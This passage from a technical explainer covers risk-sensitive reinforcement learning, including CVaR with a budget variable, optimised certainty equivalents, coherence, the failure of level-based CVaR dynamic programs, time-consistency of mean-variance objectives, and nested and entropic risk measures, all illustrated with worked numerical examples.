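But that fixed point need not maximize the stated objective. In the second step of the two-step example, both actions have deterministic results, so a penalty on future variability is zero for both. The agent therefore takes the reward of 1 regardless of what it has already collected, and never chooses "offset", even if its state includes the accumulated reward.

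## CVaR and its budget variable

Searching over one extra number also works for CVaR. At level α, CVaR is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1 it equals the expected return, and as α falls towards 0 it approaches the worst possible return. Banking regulation relies heavily on CVaR (Godbout and Durand, 2025, *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*).

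The worst fraction α may end in the middle of a group of equal outcomes. Suppose a run returns 0 with probability 0.1 and 10 otherwise, and α = 0.25. The worst quarter contains all the runs that return 0, and runs that return 10 make up the remaining 0.15, so CVaR is (0.1 × 0 + 0.15 × 10)/0.25 = 6.

### Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula

In 2000, R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev showed how to compute CVaR without first sorting the outcomes:

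CVaR(W) = max over b of { b − (1/α) E[(b − W)₊] }.

Here (x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, so (b − W)₊ is the amount by which the return W falls short of b.

To see why this works, suppose b rises by a small amount ε. The first term grows by ε, but the shortfall also grows by ε in every run that returns less than b, which subtracts ε P(W < b)/α. Raising b therefore increases the total as long as less than a fraction α of runs fall below it, so the best b is the return that separates the worst fraction α from the rest. Only the worst runs have a shortfall at that b, so dividing the expected shortfall by α gives the average shortfall over the worst fraction α. Subtracting this average from b gives those runs' average return. In the example above, the best b is 10, and the formula gives 10 − 4 × (0.1 × 10) = 6.

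### Bäuerle and Ott's method

Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott applied the formula to Markov decision processes in 2011. The best CVaR is a maximum over both policies and values of b, and the two maxima can be taken in either order. An agent can therefore find the policy with the smallest expected shortfall below b for each fixed b, then search for the best b.

The inner problem maximizes an expected utility of the return, so the backward recursion for expected utilities solves it. Instead of the accumulated reward, the agent tracks a *budget*, which starts at b and falls by the amount of each reward. The final budget is b − W, and its positive part is the shortfall, so the final utility is −(b − W)₊/α.

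The outer problem is to find the b that maximizes b plus the best value of the inner problem. Any policy that is optimal for that b also has the highest CVaR, as with the right target for mean-variance.

The budget carries the same information as the accumulated reward, since each equals b minus the other. The stock that Ávila Pires and colleagues use is the negative of the budget, rescaled when there is discounting. The idea of adding such a variable predates its use for CVaR. The survey *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) traces it to a 1977 paper on expected utility, and Ávila Pires and colleagues credit Kreps with a similar quantity in the same year. Bäuerle and Glauner extended the method in 2021 to spectral risk measures, which average CVaR over several levels. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) still tracks the accumulated cost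 in the state for objectives of this kind.

### An example in two stages

Let α = 1/2. With probability 1/2, the run ends with a reward of 10. Otherwise, the agent chooses between a reward of 0 and a gamble that gives −1 or 3 with equal probability.

If the agent plans to take the sure 0, half of its runs return 0 and half return 10, so its CVaR is 0. If it plans to gamble, the worst half of its runs return −1 or 3 equally often, so its CVaR is 1. The table gives the value of b − 2E[(b − W)₊] for each plan.

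| b | Plan to take the sure 0 | Plan to gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 12 | −2 | −1 |

The highest value is 1, which the gamble reaches at every b from 3 to 10. Suppose the agent starts with a budget of 3. If the run does not pay 10, the agent reaches the choice with its budget still at 3. The sure 0 would leave a shortfall of 3. The gamble leaves a shortfall of 4 or 0, which averages 2, so the agent gambles.

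An agent that recomputes CVaR at the choice takes the sure 0 instead, because the worst half of the gamble is the −1, which gives the gamble a CVaR of −1. If the agent always behaves this way, its CVaR measured from the start is 0 rather than 1.

The second agent ignores the runs that return 10. When all runs are judged from the start, those are the better half, so both results of the gamble belong to the worse half and only their average matters. Many reinforcement learning programs act like the second agent. They learn the distribution of the future return and pick the action with the least risk at each step. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* that such programs can fail to converge.

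### The budget recovers a policy and not the ranking

The budget does not make CVaR an expected reward, because CVaR, like mean-variance, fails the equal-mixture test. At α = 1/2, a sure 0 has a CVaR of 0. So does a gamble that pays −1 with probability 1/4 and 1 otherwise, since its worst half is −1 and 1 in equal parts. An even mixture of the two returns −1 in an eighth of runs and 0 in half of them. Its worst half is one quarter −1 and three quarters 0, so its CVaR is −0.25.

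| Policy | CVaR | Value with b = 0 | Value with b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Gamble | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Even mixture | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

For any fixed b, the mixture's value is the average of the values of the sure 0 and the gamble, as it must be for an expected reward. But the sure 0 attains its CVaR at b = 0 and the gamble attains its CVaR at b = 1, while the mixture's CVaR must use a single b for both.

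Each fixed b therefore gives a reward with its own ranking of the policies, and none of these rankings matches CVaR's. The gamble ranks last when b = 0, and the sure 0 ranks last when b = 1. Choosing the right b recovers an optimal policy for CVaR but not the full ranking, just as choosing the right target does for mean-variance.

The CVaR of a mixture of policies never exceeds the weighted average of the policies' CVaRs, so an agent cannot gain by choosing among them at random. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, use this property to restrict their search to deterministic policies. The penalised mean-variance objective has the same property.

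The best achievable value can also have several peaks as b varies. In the last example, the better of the two policies has a value of 0 at b = 0 and at b = 1, but both policies have a value of only −1/3 at b = 1/3. An algorithm that alternates between optimizing the policy and optimizing b can therefore get stuck, as it can with a target.

For a fixed policy, the CVaR formula is piecewise linear in b and bends only at returns that the policy can produce, so some best b is always a possible return. If all rewards are whole numbers, it is enough to try whole numbers. The mean-variance search can't be limited to possible returns in this way, because the right target is an average return, which can lie anywhere between them.

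### One formula for both objectives

Aharon Ben-Tal and Marc Teboulle studied a family of objectives that contains both. The *optimised certainty equivalent* for a utility function u is

max over b of { b + E[u(W − b)] }.

One can think of b as an amount the agent counts on in advance, and of u as its valuation of the surplus or deficit. Different functions u give different objectives:

| Objective | u(t) | Best b |
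|---|---|---|
| Expected return | t | Any |
| Entropic risk | (1 − e^(−βt))/β | The entropic risk value itself |
| CVaR | t/α if t < 0, otherwise 0 | The return that separates the worst fraction α |
| Mean-variance | t − λt² | The expected return |

For mean-variance, the expression inside the maximum becomes E[W] − λE[(W − b)²]. This is the fixed-target formula, with the target now called b.

Wang and colleagues prove that Bäuerle and Ott's method works for the whole family. For some starting budget, a policy that maximizes expected reward in the enlarged process is also optimal for the original objective. This policy is deterministic and depends only on the time, the state and the remaining budget. The proof swaps the two maxima and does not require u to be increasing, so it applies to u(t) = t − λt² as well as to CVaR, provided the search covers every b that might be best.

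The same budget variable works for both CVaR and mean-variance, by the same theorem, so it is misleading to say that it works only for CVaR.

The agent doesn't need to search with entropic risk, because changing b only rescales the exponential part of the utility and doesn't change the order of the policies. With expected return, b cancels out. With CVaR and mean-variance, the order can change with b, so the agent has to search.

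### When a better outcome lowers the score

With λ = 1, the mean-variance score of an even chance of 0 or 4 is 2 − 4 = −2. A sure 0 scores 0, so the agent prefers it, even though the gamble never yields less and yields more half the time.

CVaR never penalises a better outcome in this way. If one policy returns at least as much as another in every case, its shortfall below any b is no larger, so its CVaR is no lower. Wang and colleagues list the conditions on u under which Ben-Tal and Teboulle proved this property, called *monotonicity*, and other desirable ones. Apart from technical requirements, u must be concave, pass through 0 with slope 1, and never decrease. The mean-variance utility, t − λt², satisfies all of these except the last, because it falls once t exceeds 1/(2λ).

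One can also see directly where the trouble starts. Suppose an outcome has probability p and return w, and w rises slightly. Per unit of increase, the mean-variance score changes by

p[1 − 2λ(w − E[W])].

This is negative when w is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean. In the gamble on 0 or 4, that limit is 0.5 and the prize is 2 above the mean, so a small increase in the prize lowers the score by 1.5 times the increase.

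This is why a mean-variance agent with λ above 2 prefers "offset", which always returns 1, to "always 1", which returns 1 or 2. A CVaR agent never has a reason to turn the reward down, because the two plans tie when α is at most 1/2 and "always 1" is better when α is larger.

An investor who refuses free money is making a mistake, but monotonicity is the wrong requirement for the manufacturer who wants all components alike.

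CVaR also has a weakness, which is that it ignores returns above the worst fraction α. In the two-stage example, changing the payment of 10 to 1,000 leaves the best CVaR at 1. If the payment were −10 instead, CVaR would be −10 whatever the agent chose, because the runs that pay −10 already fill the worst half. Wang and colleagues suggest that a weighted sum of expected return and CVaR may be more relevant in practice. This sum is also an optimised certainty equivalent. With weight κ on the expected return, u has slope κ for a surplus and the steeper slope κ + (1 − κ)/α for a deficit.

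### A monotone relative of mean-variance

Some papers that place mean-variance in this family use a different utility. Wang and colleagues, and *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2023), define u(t) as t − λt² up to its peak at t = 1/(2λ), and hold it constant at 1/(4λ) beyond that. This restores monotonicity, but the resulting objective does not always equal E[W] − λ Var(W), although both papers label it that way.

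The gamble on 0 or 4 shows how much this can matter. With λ = 1, the flattened utility gives

max over b of { b + ½(−b − b²) + ½ × ¼ },

which is 0.25 at b = 0.5. The agent now prefers the gamble to the sure 0, and would give it the same score if the prize were 400. Under true mean-variance a prize of 400 brings the score down to −39,800.

The two objectives agree for a policy whose return never exceeds its mean by more than 1/(2λ). Wang and colleagues assume that all returns lie between 0 and 1, so the two always agree if λ is at most 0.5. For larger λ, their guarantees can apply to the flattened objective and not to the variance.

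Those guarantees describe how quickly a program can learn when it doesn't know the probabilities in the process. The budget adds little to what the program has to learn, because its update rule is simple and known. For standard algorithms, the bound on the total loss during learning is proportional to the largest size of u when t lies between −1 and 1. That size is 1/α for CVaR and 1 + λ for the flattened mean-variance objective. Small values of α make learning slow because the program rarely encounters the runs that matter. Wang and colleagues also tested their method in a small process in which every policy that ignores the past is suboptimal, and it found the optimal policy. When they gave the budget to the policy network as a plain number, training was less stable and often diverged, so they gave each possible budget its own input instead.

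### Coherence and the worst-case reading

Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed in 1999 that a sensible measure of risk should be *coherent*. For scores where higher is better, this means four things:

- A return that is never lower must not score lower.
- Adding a sure amount to the return adds the same amount to the score.
- Multiplying every return by a positive number multiplies the score by that number.
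- The sum of two returns scores at least as much as the two scores added together.

CVaR has all four properties. Mean-variance has only the second. Entropic risk is monotone but fails the third requirement, so it isn't coherent either.

The third requirement means that the choice of currency does not affect decisions. In the two-step example with λ = 1.5, "always 1" scores 1.125 and beats "offset", which scores 1. If a new unit of money doubles all the numbers and λ stays the same, the scores become 1.5 and 2, and the agent switches to "offset". A designer who changes the units must therefore also change λ. The level α needs no adjustment because it is a fraction of runs.

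Together, the third and fourth requirements reward spreading money over several investments, which is different from picking one at random. Suppose two investments each pay 0 or 2 with equal probability, and one pays 2 exactly when the other pays 0. With α = 1/2, each has a CVaR of 0. Half a share of each always pays 1, so its CVaR is 1. An investor who tosses a coin to decide which one to buy still gets 0 or 2 with equal probability, so the CVaR remains 0.

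CVaR also has a worst-case interpretation. Imagine an opponent who can change how likely each run is, but can multiply the probability of any run by at most 1/α. Then

CVaR(W) = min over ξ of E[ξW], with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1,

where ξ is the factor the opponent applies to each run. In the example in two stages, the opponent can at most double a probability. Against the gambling plan, the opponent rules out the runs that pay 10 and doubles the others. Results of −1 and 3 then each have probability 1/2, and the expected return is 1, the same as the CVaR. An agent that maximizes CVaR is therefore also protecting itself against errors in its model of the process, as long as the errors stay within this limit.

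No factor in this formula is negative, so raising a return can never lower the result, which is what monotonicity requires. For mean-variance, the corresponding factor is 1 − 2λ(w − E[W]), from the calculation above. In the gamble on 0 or 4, it is −3 for the prize, and an opponent who changes probabilities could not produce a negative factor.

### Carrying the risk level instead of the budget

The worst-case form provided another way to plan, using the level α instead of the budget. The budget's range depends on the rewards, but α always lies between 0 and 1, so a designer could use the same grid of levels in every problem. One calculation also seemed to be enough to find the optimal policy for every α. Chow, Tamar, Mannor and Pavone proposed such a method in 2015, and many later papers built on it.

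The method starts from a correct formula by Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler. Suppose the process first moves to state s with probability p(s), and the policy is fixed. Then

CVaR at level α = min over ξ of Σ p(s) ξ(s) × (CVaR from s at level αξ(s)),

where again 0 ≤ ξ(s) ≤ 1/α and the average of ξ is 1. If the opponent makes a state twice as likely, the level in that state doubles. In the example in two stages, the opponent doubles the probability of the choice, so the level there rises from 1/2 to 1. At level 1 CVaR is just the expected return, and the gamble has an expected return of 1 against 0. The changed level leads to the same decision as the budget, while the agent that computes CVaR afresh goes wrong because it keeps the level at 1/2.

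Chow and colleagues turned this into a dynamic program by taking the best action inside the formula, separately for every state and level. Hau and colleagues show that this step is invalid. In the real problem, the agent chooses a policy and the opponent then picks the worst factors for it, whereas in the dynamic program the opponent picks the factors first and the agent responds. Moving second is an advantage, so the value the program computes can be higher than any policy achieves.

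Their counterexample has two equally likely starting states and α = 0.5. In one state the agent receives 10. In the other it chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that pays −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The CVaR of the whole run is 0 with the sure option. With the gamble it is

(0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14.

The best possible CVaR is therefore 0. Let z be the probability that the opponent gives to the state with the choice. With these numbers, z is also the level in that state. Under the opponent's factors, the expected value is 10 − 10z for the sure option and the larger of 10 − 60z and 90z − 50 for the gamble.

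| z | Sure 0 | Gamble | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 | −14 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The opponent would choose z = 1 against the sure option and z = 0.4 against the gamble. The program takes the better action for each z and then minimizes the result over z, which gives 4 at z = 0.6. No policy has a CVaR of 4. A finer grid of levels does not help, because the error is in the equation itself.

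In this example the two actions tie at z = 0.6, so the program might still return the right policy even though its value is wrong. Hau and colleagues therefore give a second example with three actions, again with α = 0.5. The program computes a CVaR of 100 but picks an action whose true CVaR is 0, while another action would give 50. These numbers can be reproduced with a reward of 200 with probability 1/2, and otherwise a choice among the actions in the table.

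| Action | Result | True CVaR of the whole run | CVaR at the choice, at level 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Large gamble | −600 with probability 1/4, otherwise 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Small gamble | −100 or 300, equally likely | 50 | −100 |

In the program's solution, the opponent does best to leave the probabilities unchanged. The level at the choice is then still 0.5, where the best action is worth 0, and the average of 0 and 200 is 100. So the agent takes, say, the sure 0. But the worst half of its runs now all return 0, and an opponent who knew this would put the whole probability on them. The program rules out that move because its solution at higher levels has the agent take the large gamble, which returns 300 on average. The agent never actually takes that gamble. The program does not choose the small gamble at any level, although it is the only optimal action at α = 0.5.

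Hau and colleagues show that the loss can be arbitrarily large and can occur at any α strictly between 0 and 1. Their result contradicts two theorems by Chow and colleagues and affects papers that reused the method, including one on motion planning for automated vehicles. Pflug and Pichler's original formula is still correct for evaluating a fixed policy whose actions do not depend on the level.

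Godbout and Durand attribute the failure to a mismatch between the opponent's best factors for a policy and the levels on which that policy acts. In the example, the worst case for the sure option requires a level of 1 at the choice, but the policy takes that option only at levels up to 0.5, so no assignment of levels satisfies both conditions. They prove that the program's value for a policy is never below the policy's true CVaR, and that the two are equal exactly when a consistent assignment exists. Such an assignment always exists if the policy's actions do not depend on the level.

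Godbout and Durand also use the second example to show that no single policy based on levels is optimal for every α. Starting from α = 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, the worst case for the optimal policy leads to the same level of 0.5 at the choice, but the optimal actions there are the sure 0, the small gamble and the large gamble respectively. A policy that depends only on the state and the level cannot match all three. They advise designers to train a policy for one chosen α, as budget methods do. They still see practical value in a variable that stays between 0 and 1, and leave open whether an exact method for a single α could use it.

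Budget methods avoid the error because both of their steps are maximisations, and the order of two maximisations doesn't matter. Hau and colleagues find that carrying the level works for value at risk, the return at the boundary of the worst fraction α, for the same reason, since its formula has a maximum over levels where the CVaR formula has a minimum. A published formula of this type for a third measure, entropic value at risk, was wrong even for a fixed policy. Hau and colleagues correct it, but the corrected formula still fails when the agent uses it to choose actions.

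## Why the agent abandons its own plan

An agent that has found the best mean-variance plan may later abandon it. If it solves the problem again partway through the run, it can get a different answer, even if its model of the process was right and λ has not changed. CVaR has the same defect, as the two-stage example showed.

A plan is *time-consistent* if it is optimal at the start and the rest of it is still optimal when the agent re-solves the problem at any later point. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem*, use this definition and equate time-consistency with Bellman's principle of optimality. Plans that maximize expected return satisfy the principle, so dynamic programming can solve the last step first and never revise it.

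### One plan and three agents

In the two-step example with λ = 8, the best plan from the start is "offset", with a score of 1. Suppose the agent plays, wins 1 and then solves the rest of the problem afresh. Its return will be 1 if it turns down the second reward and 2 if it takes it. Neither choice has any variance, so 2 is better and the agent takes the reward. It also takes the second reward after a first reward of 0.

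By the second step, the accumulated reward is a known constant that raises the mean of every option equally and adds nothing to the variance. An agent that re-solves the problem at that step therefore ignores the accumulated reward, but "offset" depends on it.

What happens then depends on whether the agent can bind itself to the plan and, if it can't, whether it knows that in advance.

| Agent | What it does | Return | Score from the start |
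|---|---|---|---|
| Commits to its plan | Plays and offsets | 1 | 1 |
| Re-solves without foreseeing it | Plays, then takes 1 either way | 1 or 2 | −0.5 |
| Foresees that it will re-solve | Stops at once | 0 | 0 |

The second agent does worse than if it had never played, because it accepts the first gamble only as part of a plan it later drops. The third agent knows that playing would lead to "always 1", which scores −0.5, so it stops.

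The loss depends on λ. When λ is below 2, "always 1" is the best plan and no agent departs from it. Between 2 and 6, both agents that cannot commit end up with "always 1". At λ = 3, that plan scores 0.75, while "offset" scores 1. Above 6, the agent with foresight stops.

At λ = 8, the agent with foresight would give up any fixed amount of reward below 1 for a device that removed the second reward after a win, while the agent without foresight sees no need for the device. An agent that maximizes an expected utility of its return and knows its accumulated reward never gains from losing an option in this way.

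### The term that breaks the recursion

Let S be the agent's situation after the first step, meaning the new state and the first reward. The law of total variance splits the variance of the return into two parts:

Var(W) = E[Var(W|S)] + Var(E[W|S]).

The second part, the spread between the mean returns in different situations, is what θ measured in Sobel's recursion. The mean-variance score is therefore

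score at the start = E[score in S] − λ Var(E[W|S]).

Without the last term, this would be an ordinary Bellman recursion, and the agent could maximize the score in each situation separately. The table shows the effect of that term in the example.

| Plan | Score after a first reward of 0 | Score after a first reward of 1 | Average | Penalty for the spread | Score at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
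| Offset | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 |

Taking the second reward after a win raises the later score from 1 to 2 but lowers the score at the start by 1.5. In a Bellman recursion, a later improvement can never make the present value worse. It can here because the spread term depends on the mean returns in all situations together, and an agent that has reached one situation no longer counts the others. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give the same explanation, that the overall variance can't be found by averaging later variances in the way the overall mean can be found by averaging later means.

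The conflict disappears if the mean return is the same in every situation, whatever the agent does, or if all the randomness comes after the agent's last decision.

### The dispute over turning down a reward

After a win, the committed agent turns down a reward it could take without losing anything. Mannor and Tsitsiklis warn of a more extreme case, in which an agent that has received unexpectedly large early rewards seeks losses to keep the variance small. They call such policies counterintuitive.

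It is easy to run two complaints together here, that the agent wastes reward and that it changes its mind. An objective can have either fault without the other, even if the agent knows its accumulated reward:

| Objective | Can favour turning down a free reward | Can lead the agent to abandon its plan |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-variance | Yes | Yes |
| CVaR | No | Yes |
| Squared distance from a fixed target | Yes | No |
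| Entropic risk | No | No |

The first fault, the failure of monotonicity, is already present in the agent's initial plan. Re-solving removes the waste in the two-step example, but it gives a worse score when measured from the start.

Whether the change of mind is irrational depends on whether outcomes that can no longer happen should still count. Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, cite work by the economist Mark Machina and others showing that preferences that violate independence lead to inconsistent behaviour over time. Kupper and Schachermayer add the proviso that this happens if the agent does not update its preferences adequately.

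One such update would keep counting the branch that did not occur. An agent that has won 1 would then compare whole plans, as it did at the start. The plan of taking the second reward would still return 1 or 2 and score −0.5, so the agent would turn the reward down without being forced to. The obvious objection is that the agent gives up a sure gain because of a loss it has already escaped.

As with the independence axiom, the objection is strong for an agent that has only one run and weaker for the manufacturer, who makes a batch. If the first layer on one component comes out thick, the right response is a thin second layer. Re-solving for that component alone would be a mistake because it replaces the variance across the batch with the variance of that component's remaining layer. For the fund manager, the strength of the objection depends on whether anyone will compare this year's result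 with results from other years or other managers.

### Commitment and the fixed target

The simplest response is to stick to the original plan, which the finance literature calls *pre-commitment*. The agent gets the best score as measured from the start, but it can't switch to a plan it later prefers.

A fixed target makes this easy to implement. With λ = 8 and the target held at 1, an agent that has already won 1 gets a utility of 1 if it stops and 2 − 8 = −6 if it takes the second reward, so it maximises its own objective by turning the reward down. With a fixed target, the objective is an expected utility, so an agent that tracks its accumulated reward has no reason to depart from the plan.

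The inconsistency now lies in the choice of target. If the agent chooses a new target after winning 1, the best one is now 2, the mean of the sure return of 2. A designer can therefore commit an agent to its plan by giving it a reward with a fixed target, but the designer may also want to change that target halfway through the run.

In the portfolio problem, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz show that the investor's initial wealth stays in the formula for every later decision. An investor who solves the problem again after one period uses current wealth instead. Their formulas imply that the new plan matches the old one only if current wealth is exactly what the investor had expected. Each unit of wealth above that expectation raises the new plan's target for final wealth by one unit plus the riskless growth on it. After a surprise gain, an investor who keeps the original plan takes less risk, while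 one who solves the problem again raises the target and takes as much risk as if there had been no surprise.

### Equilibrium between successive selves

If the agent cannot commit to a plan, it can plan around its own future behaviour. The problem becomes a game in which a different self controls each step. Each self maximizes the mean-variance score as it stands at that step, taking the later selves' choices as given. In an *equilibrium policy*, no self can gain by changing only its own action. The agent that stops at once in the two-step example follows such a policy.

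Suleyman Basak and Georgy Chabakauri applied the idea to continuous-time investment in 2010. Tomas Björk and Agatha Murgoci, with several co-authors, developed it for both continuous and discrete time. To find an equilibrium, one works backward through a system of equations that adjust the expected later score by an extra term, which for mean-variance is the spread between later means.

In the last period of the portfolio problem, current wealth adds the same constant to the outcome of every option, so the last self invests an amount that does not depend on wealth. The self before it then faces later gains that are independent of its own, and variances of independent gains add up. So each self solves a separate one-period problem and invests an amount that depends only on the time.

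Let G be the growth of one riskless unit over all N periods, and x₀ the initial wealth. Let hₙ be the square of the best Sharpe ratio in period n, here the average gain over the riskless asset divided by the standard deviation. In the notation used here, the scores that Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz derive are

commitment: x₀G + [(1 + h₁)(1 + h₂)…(1 + h_N) − 1] / (4λ), and

equilibrium: x₀G + [h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N] / (4λ).

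The two brackets are equal for a single period. Over more periods, the one with the product is larger than the one with the sum, because the committed investor reduces later positions after gains, which cancels part of the earlier variance. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give the example of a stock that is equally likely to rise by four times the interest rate or fall by the interest rate. Each hₙ is then 0.04, and the brackets are 0.48 and 0.40 after 10 periods, and 2.24 and 1.20 after 30.

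Li and Ng's market offers far better returns for the risk, with each hₙ about 1.46, so commitment matters much more there. The table applies the formulas to their example, with four periods, λ = 2 and an initial wealth of 1. It includes an investor who chooses a new plan each period without foreseeing that they will do so.

| Investor | Amount in risky assets at the start | Average final wealth | Score from the start |
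|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | About 26 | 10.1 | 5.66 |
| Re-solves each period | About 26 | 10.1 | About −39 |
| Follows the equilibrium | About 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.90 |

The investor who re-solves has the same average final wealth as the committed one but about eleven times the variance. Both start with a large position that makes sense only if later positions shrink after gains. The equilibrium investor knows that later positions won't shrink this way, so he starts with a small one.

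An equilibrium policy needs no commitment device, but it is generally not optimal when judged from the start. Much of the literature still calls equilibrium policies time-consistent or dynamically optimal. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz reject the label "time-consistent" because their definition also requires the policy to be optimal at the start. The term's meaning therefore varies between papers.

The loss can be arbitrarily large in a related problem that Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz take from Björk and his co-authors. An agent steers a position that random shocks also move. Its penalty is the sum of the squares of its steering efforts, plus the square of the *average* final position. Suppose there are two steps, the position starts at 0, and the shocks have mean 0 and variance σ². The best plan is to do nothing, since the shocks average out and the penalty is 0.

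After the first shock, however, an agent at position x expects to end there unless it acts. It minimizes a² + (x + a)², so it steers back by x/2. Evaluated before the first shock, these corrections add σ²/4 to the objective on average without improving the average final position, which was already 0. The objective's equilibrium value therefore grows without limit as the shocks get larger.

A cruder approach is to apply the mean-variance score only to the next period. In the two-step example with λ = 3, playing gives an immediate reward with mean 0.5 and variance 0.25, for a score of −0.25. An agent that considers only this reward therefore stops and gets 0, while the equilibrium agent plays and gets 0.75.

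### Nested risk measures

Another response is to change the objective so that the recursion holds. The agent starts at the last step and applies a risk measure to the uncertainty there, which gives a single number for each situation. One step earlier, it applies the measure to those numbers, and so on back to the start. Andrzej Ruszczyński developed this kind of risk-averse dynamic programming for Markov decision processes in 2010.

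The resulting *nested* measure is consistent because it uses each later value as a later agent would compute it, but it is a different objective from the original. Suppose α = 1/2 and an agent receives 0 or 2 with equal probability at each of two steps. The total is 0, 2 or 4 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the ordinary CVaR, which is the average of the worst half, is 1. In the nested version, the second step is worth 0 because its worst half is 0. The first step then has values of 0 and 2, whose worst half is also 0, so the nested score is 0.

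If a single draw decided the same total, the nested score would be 1. So a nested measure can give different scores to two returns with the same distribution, depending on when the agent learns the result. This is a drawback for an agent that cares only about the final total, but someone who has to meet obligations along the way may have good reason to care when they learn it.

Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, consider monotone measures that can depend only on the distribution of the return and on how information about it arrives. They show that, under mild conditions, every time-consistent measure of this kind is nested, and the measure at each step depends only on the distribution of the next value given present information. If the measure is also coherent, each step takes the worst case over a set of weighted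 averages of CVaR at different levels.

Monotonicity is essential, and nesting mean-variance itself does not work. The nested mean-variance score replaces the spread of later means with the spread of later scores:

nested score = E[score in S] − λ Var(score in S).

In the two-step example, the later scores are 1 and 1 under "offset", and 1 and 2 under "always 1". With λ = 8, the nested score is 1 for "offset" and −0.5 for "always 1", the same as before. The agent still prefers "offset" at the start but prefers the second reward after a win. The formula now uses only later scores, but raising one of them can still lower the score at the start. Nested CVaR doesn't have this conflict. At α = 1/2, "always 1" has a nested score of 1, and the agent is willing to take the second reward at both times.

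### Entropic risk as the consistent case

Can a measure be time-consistent and still depend only on the distribution of the return? Kupper and Schachermayer prove that very few can. In terms of scores where higher is better, they require the following:

- A return that is never lower does not score lower.
- Adding an amount that the agent already knows adds the same amount to the score, and a return of 0 scores 0.
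- Any chance of losing money, with no chance of a gain, gives a score below 0.
- The score at the start depends only on the distribution of the return.
- Replacing the return with its later score leaves the score at the start unchanged.

Only entropic risk and its limiting cases satisfy all five. The limit β = 0 gives expected return, and an infinite β gives the worst possible return. Negative values of β also qualify and describe an agent that likes risk.

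The proof starts from a fair coin toss that wins or loses a small amount ε. Adding some sure amount to this bet makes it worth 0 under the unknown measure, and for some β, its entropic risk is also 0. Repeating the adjusted bet produces a random walk in which every step is worth 0 under both measures. By consistency, both measures value the walk at its starting value, even if it ends by a rule that depends on its path. A suitable stopping rule can give the final position almost any bounded distribution. As ε shrinks, the two measures therefore agree on every bounded return.

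Their setting is an unlimited sequence of steps with fresh randomness at each one, but Beiglböck and colleagues prove that two periods are enough. Both results require consistency for every bounded return that the setting allows. Another objective may cause no conflict in a particular process, as mean-variance causes none in the two-step example when λ is below 2.

CVaR at levels between 0 and 1 satisfies all the conditions except consistency. Kupper and Schachermayer show that under their conditions, the score of a sum of independent returns must equal the sum of their scores. But in the example with two draws of 0 or 2, each draw has a CVaR of 0 and their sum has a CVaR of 1. Mean-variance passes this check because the means and variances of independent returns both add up. However, it violates the first condition, so the theorem does not cover it.

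Dropping the condition about known amounts allows more measures. Assuming a strict form of monotonicity and some continuity, Kupper and Schachermayer obtain exactly the measures u⁻¹(E[u(W)]) for a continuous, strictly increasing utility u. These measures rank returns by expected utility. An agent with such an objective is consistent if it judges the total return, including what it has already collected. The condition about known amounts requires that reward already collected not affect any choice, and only linear and exponential utilities satisfy this.

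Marthe and colleagues find a similar limit on computation. With a finite horizon and no discounting, dynamic programming on the original states can exactly optimize only the expected return and exponential utilities. With the mean-variance score, it produces the choices of the agent with foresight, which stops at once in the example.

Their proof shows that an objective must meet two conditions for this procedure to work in every process. If one distribution scores strictly higher than another, the order must not reverse when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third, or when the same constant is added to both. Mean-variance fails only the first condition. A square-root utility fails only the second, because the value of a gamble depends on how much the agent already has.

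By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an objective that meets the first condition and varies continuously with the distribution ranks distributions by expected utility. The second condition then rules out all utility functions except linear and exponential ones. Mean-variance fails the first condition, so Marthe and colleagues do not need monotonicity to rule it out, as Kupper and Schachermayer do.

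Exponential utility is no longer consistent over time when rewards are discounted. Take β = 1 and γ = 0.5, and suppose that after one step the agent will choose between a sure 1 and an even gamble on 0 or 4. At the start, the agent discounts these to a sure 0.5 and a gamble on 0 or 2. The gamble has an entropic value of about 0.57, so the agent plans to take it. When the choice arrives, the amounts are no longer discounted. The gamble is now worth about 0.67, which is less than the sure 1, so the agent takes the sure reward.

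Kun-Jen Chung and Sobel showed in 1987 how to compute the plan that is best as judged from the start, by changing the strength of risk aversion at every step, but the resulting policy depends on the time. In *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026) cite inconsistency and this dependence on time as reasons to prefer a recursive criterion that Porteus proposed in 1975. This criterion applies an entropic formula to the value of the next state, one step at a time, as a nested measure does.

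### Taking the whole distribution as the state

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz keep the mean-variance objective and recover Bellman's principle by changing the state. In their *population version*, the state is the probability distribution of the investor's wealth instead of the wealth itself. For a process with rewards, the state is the joint distribution of the original state and the accumulated reward.

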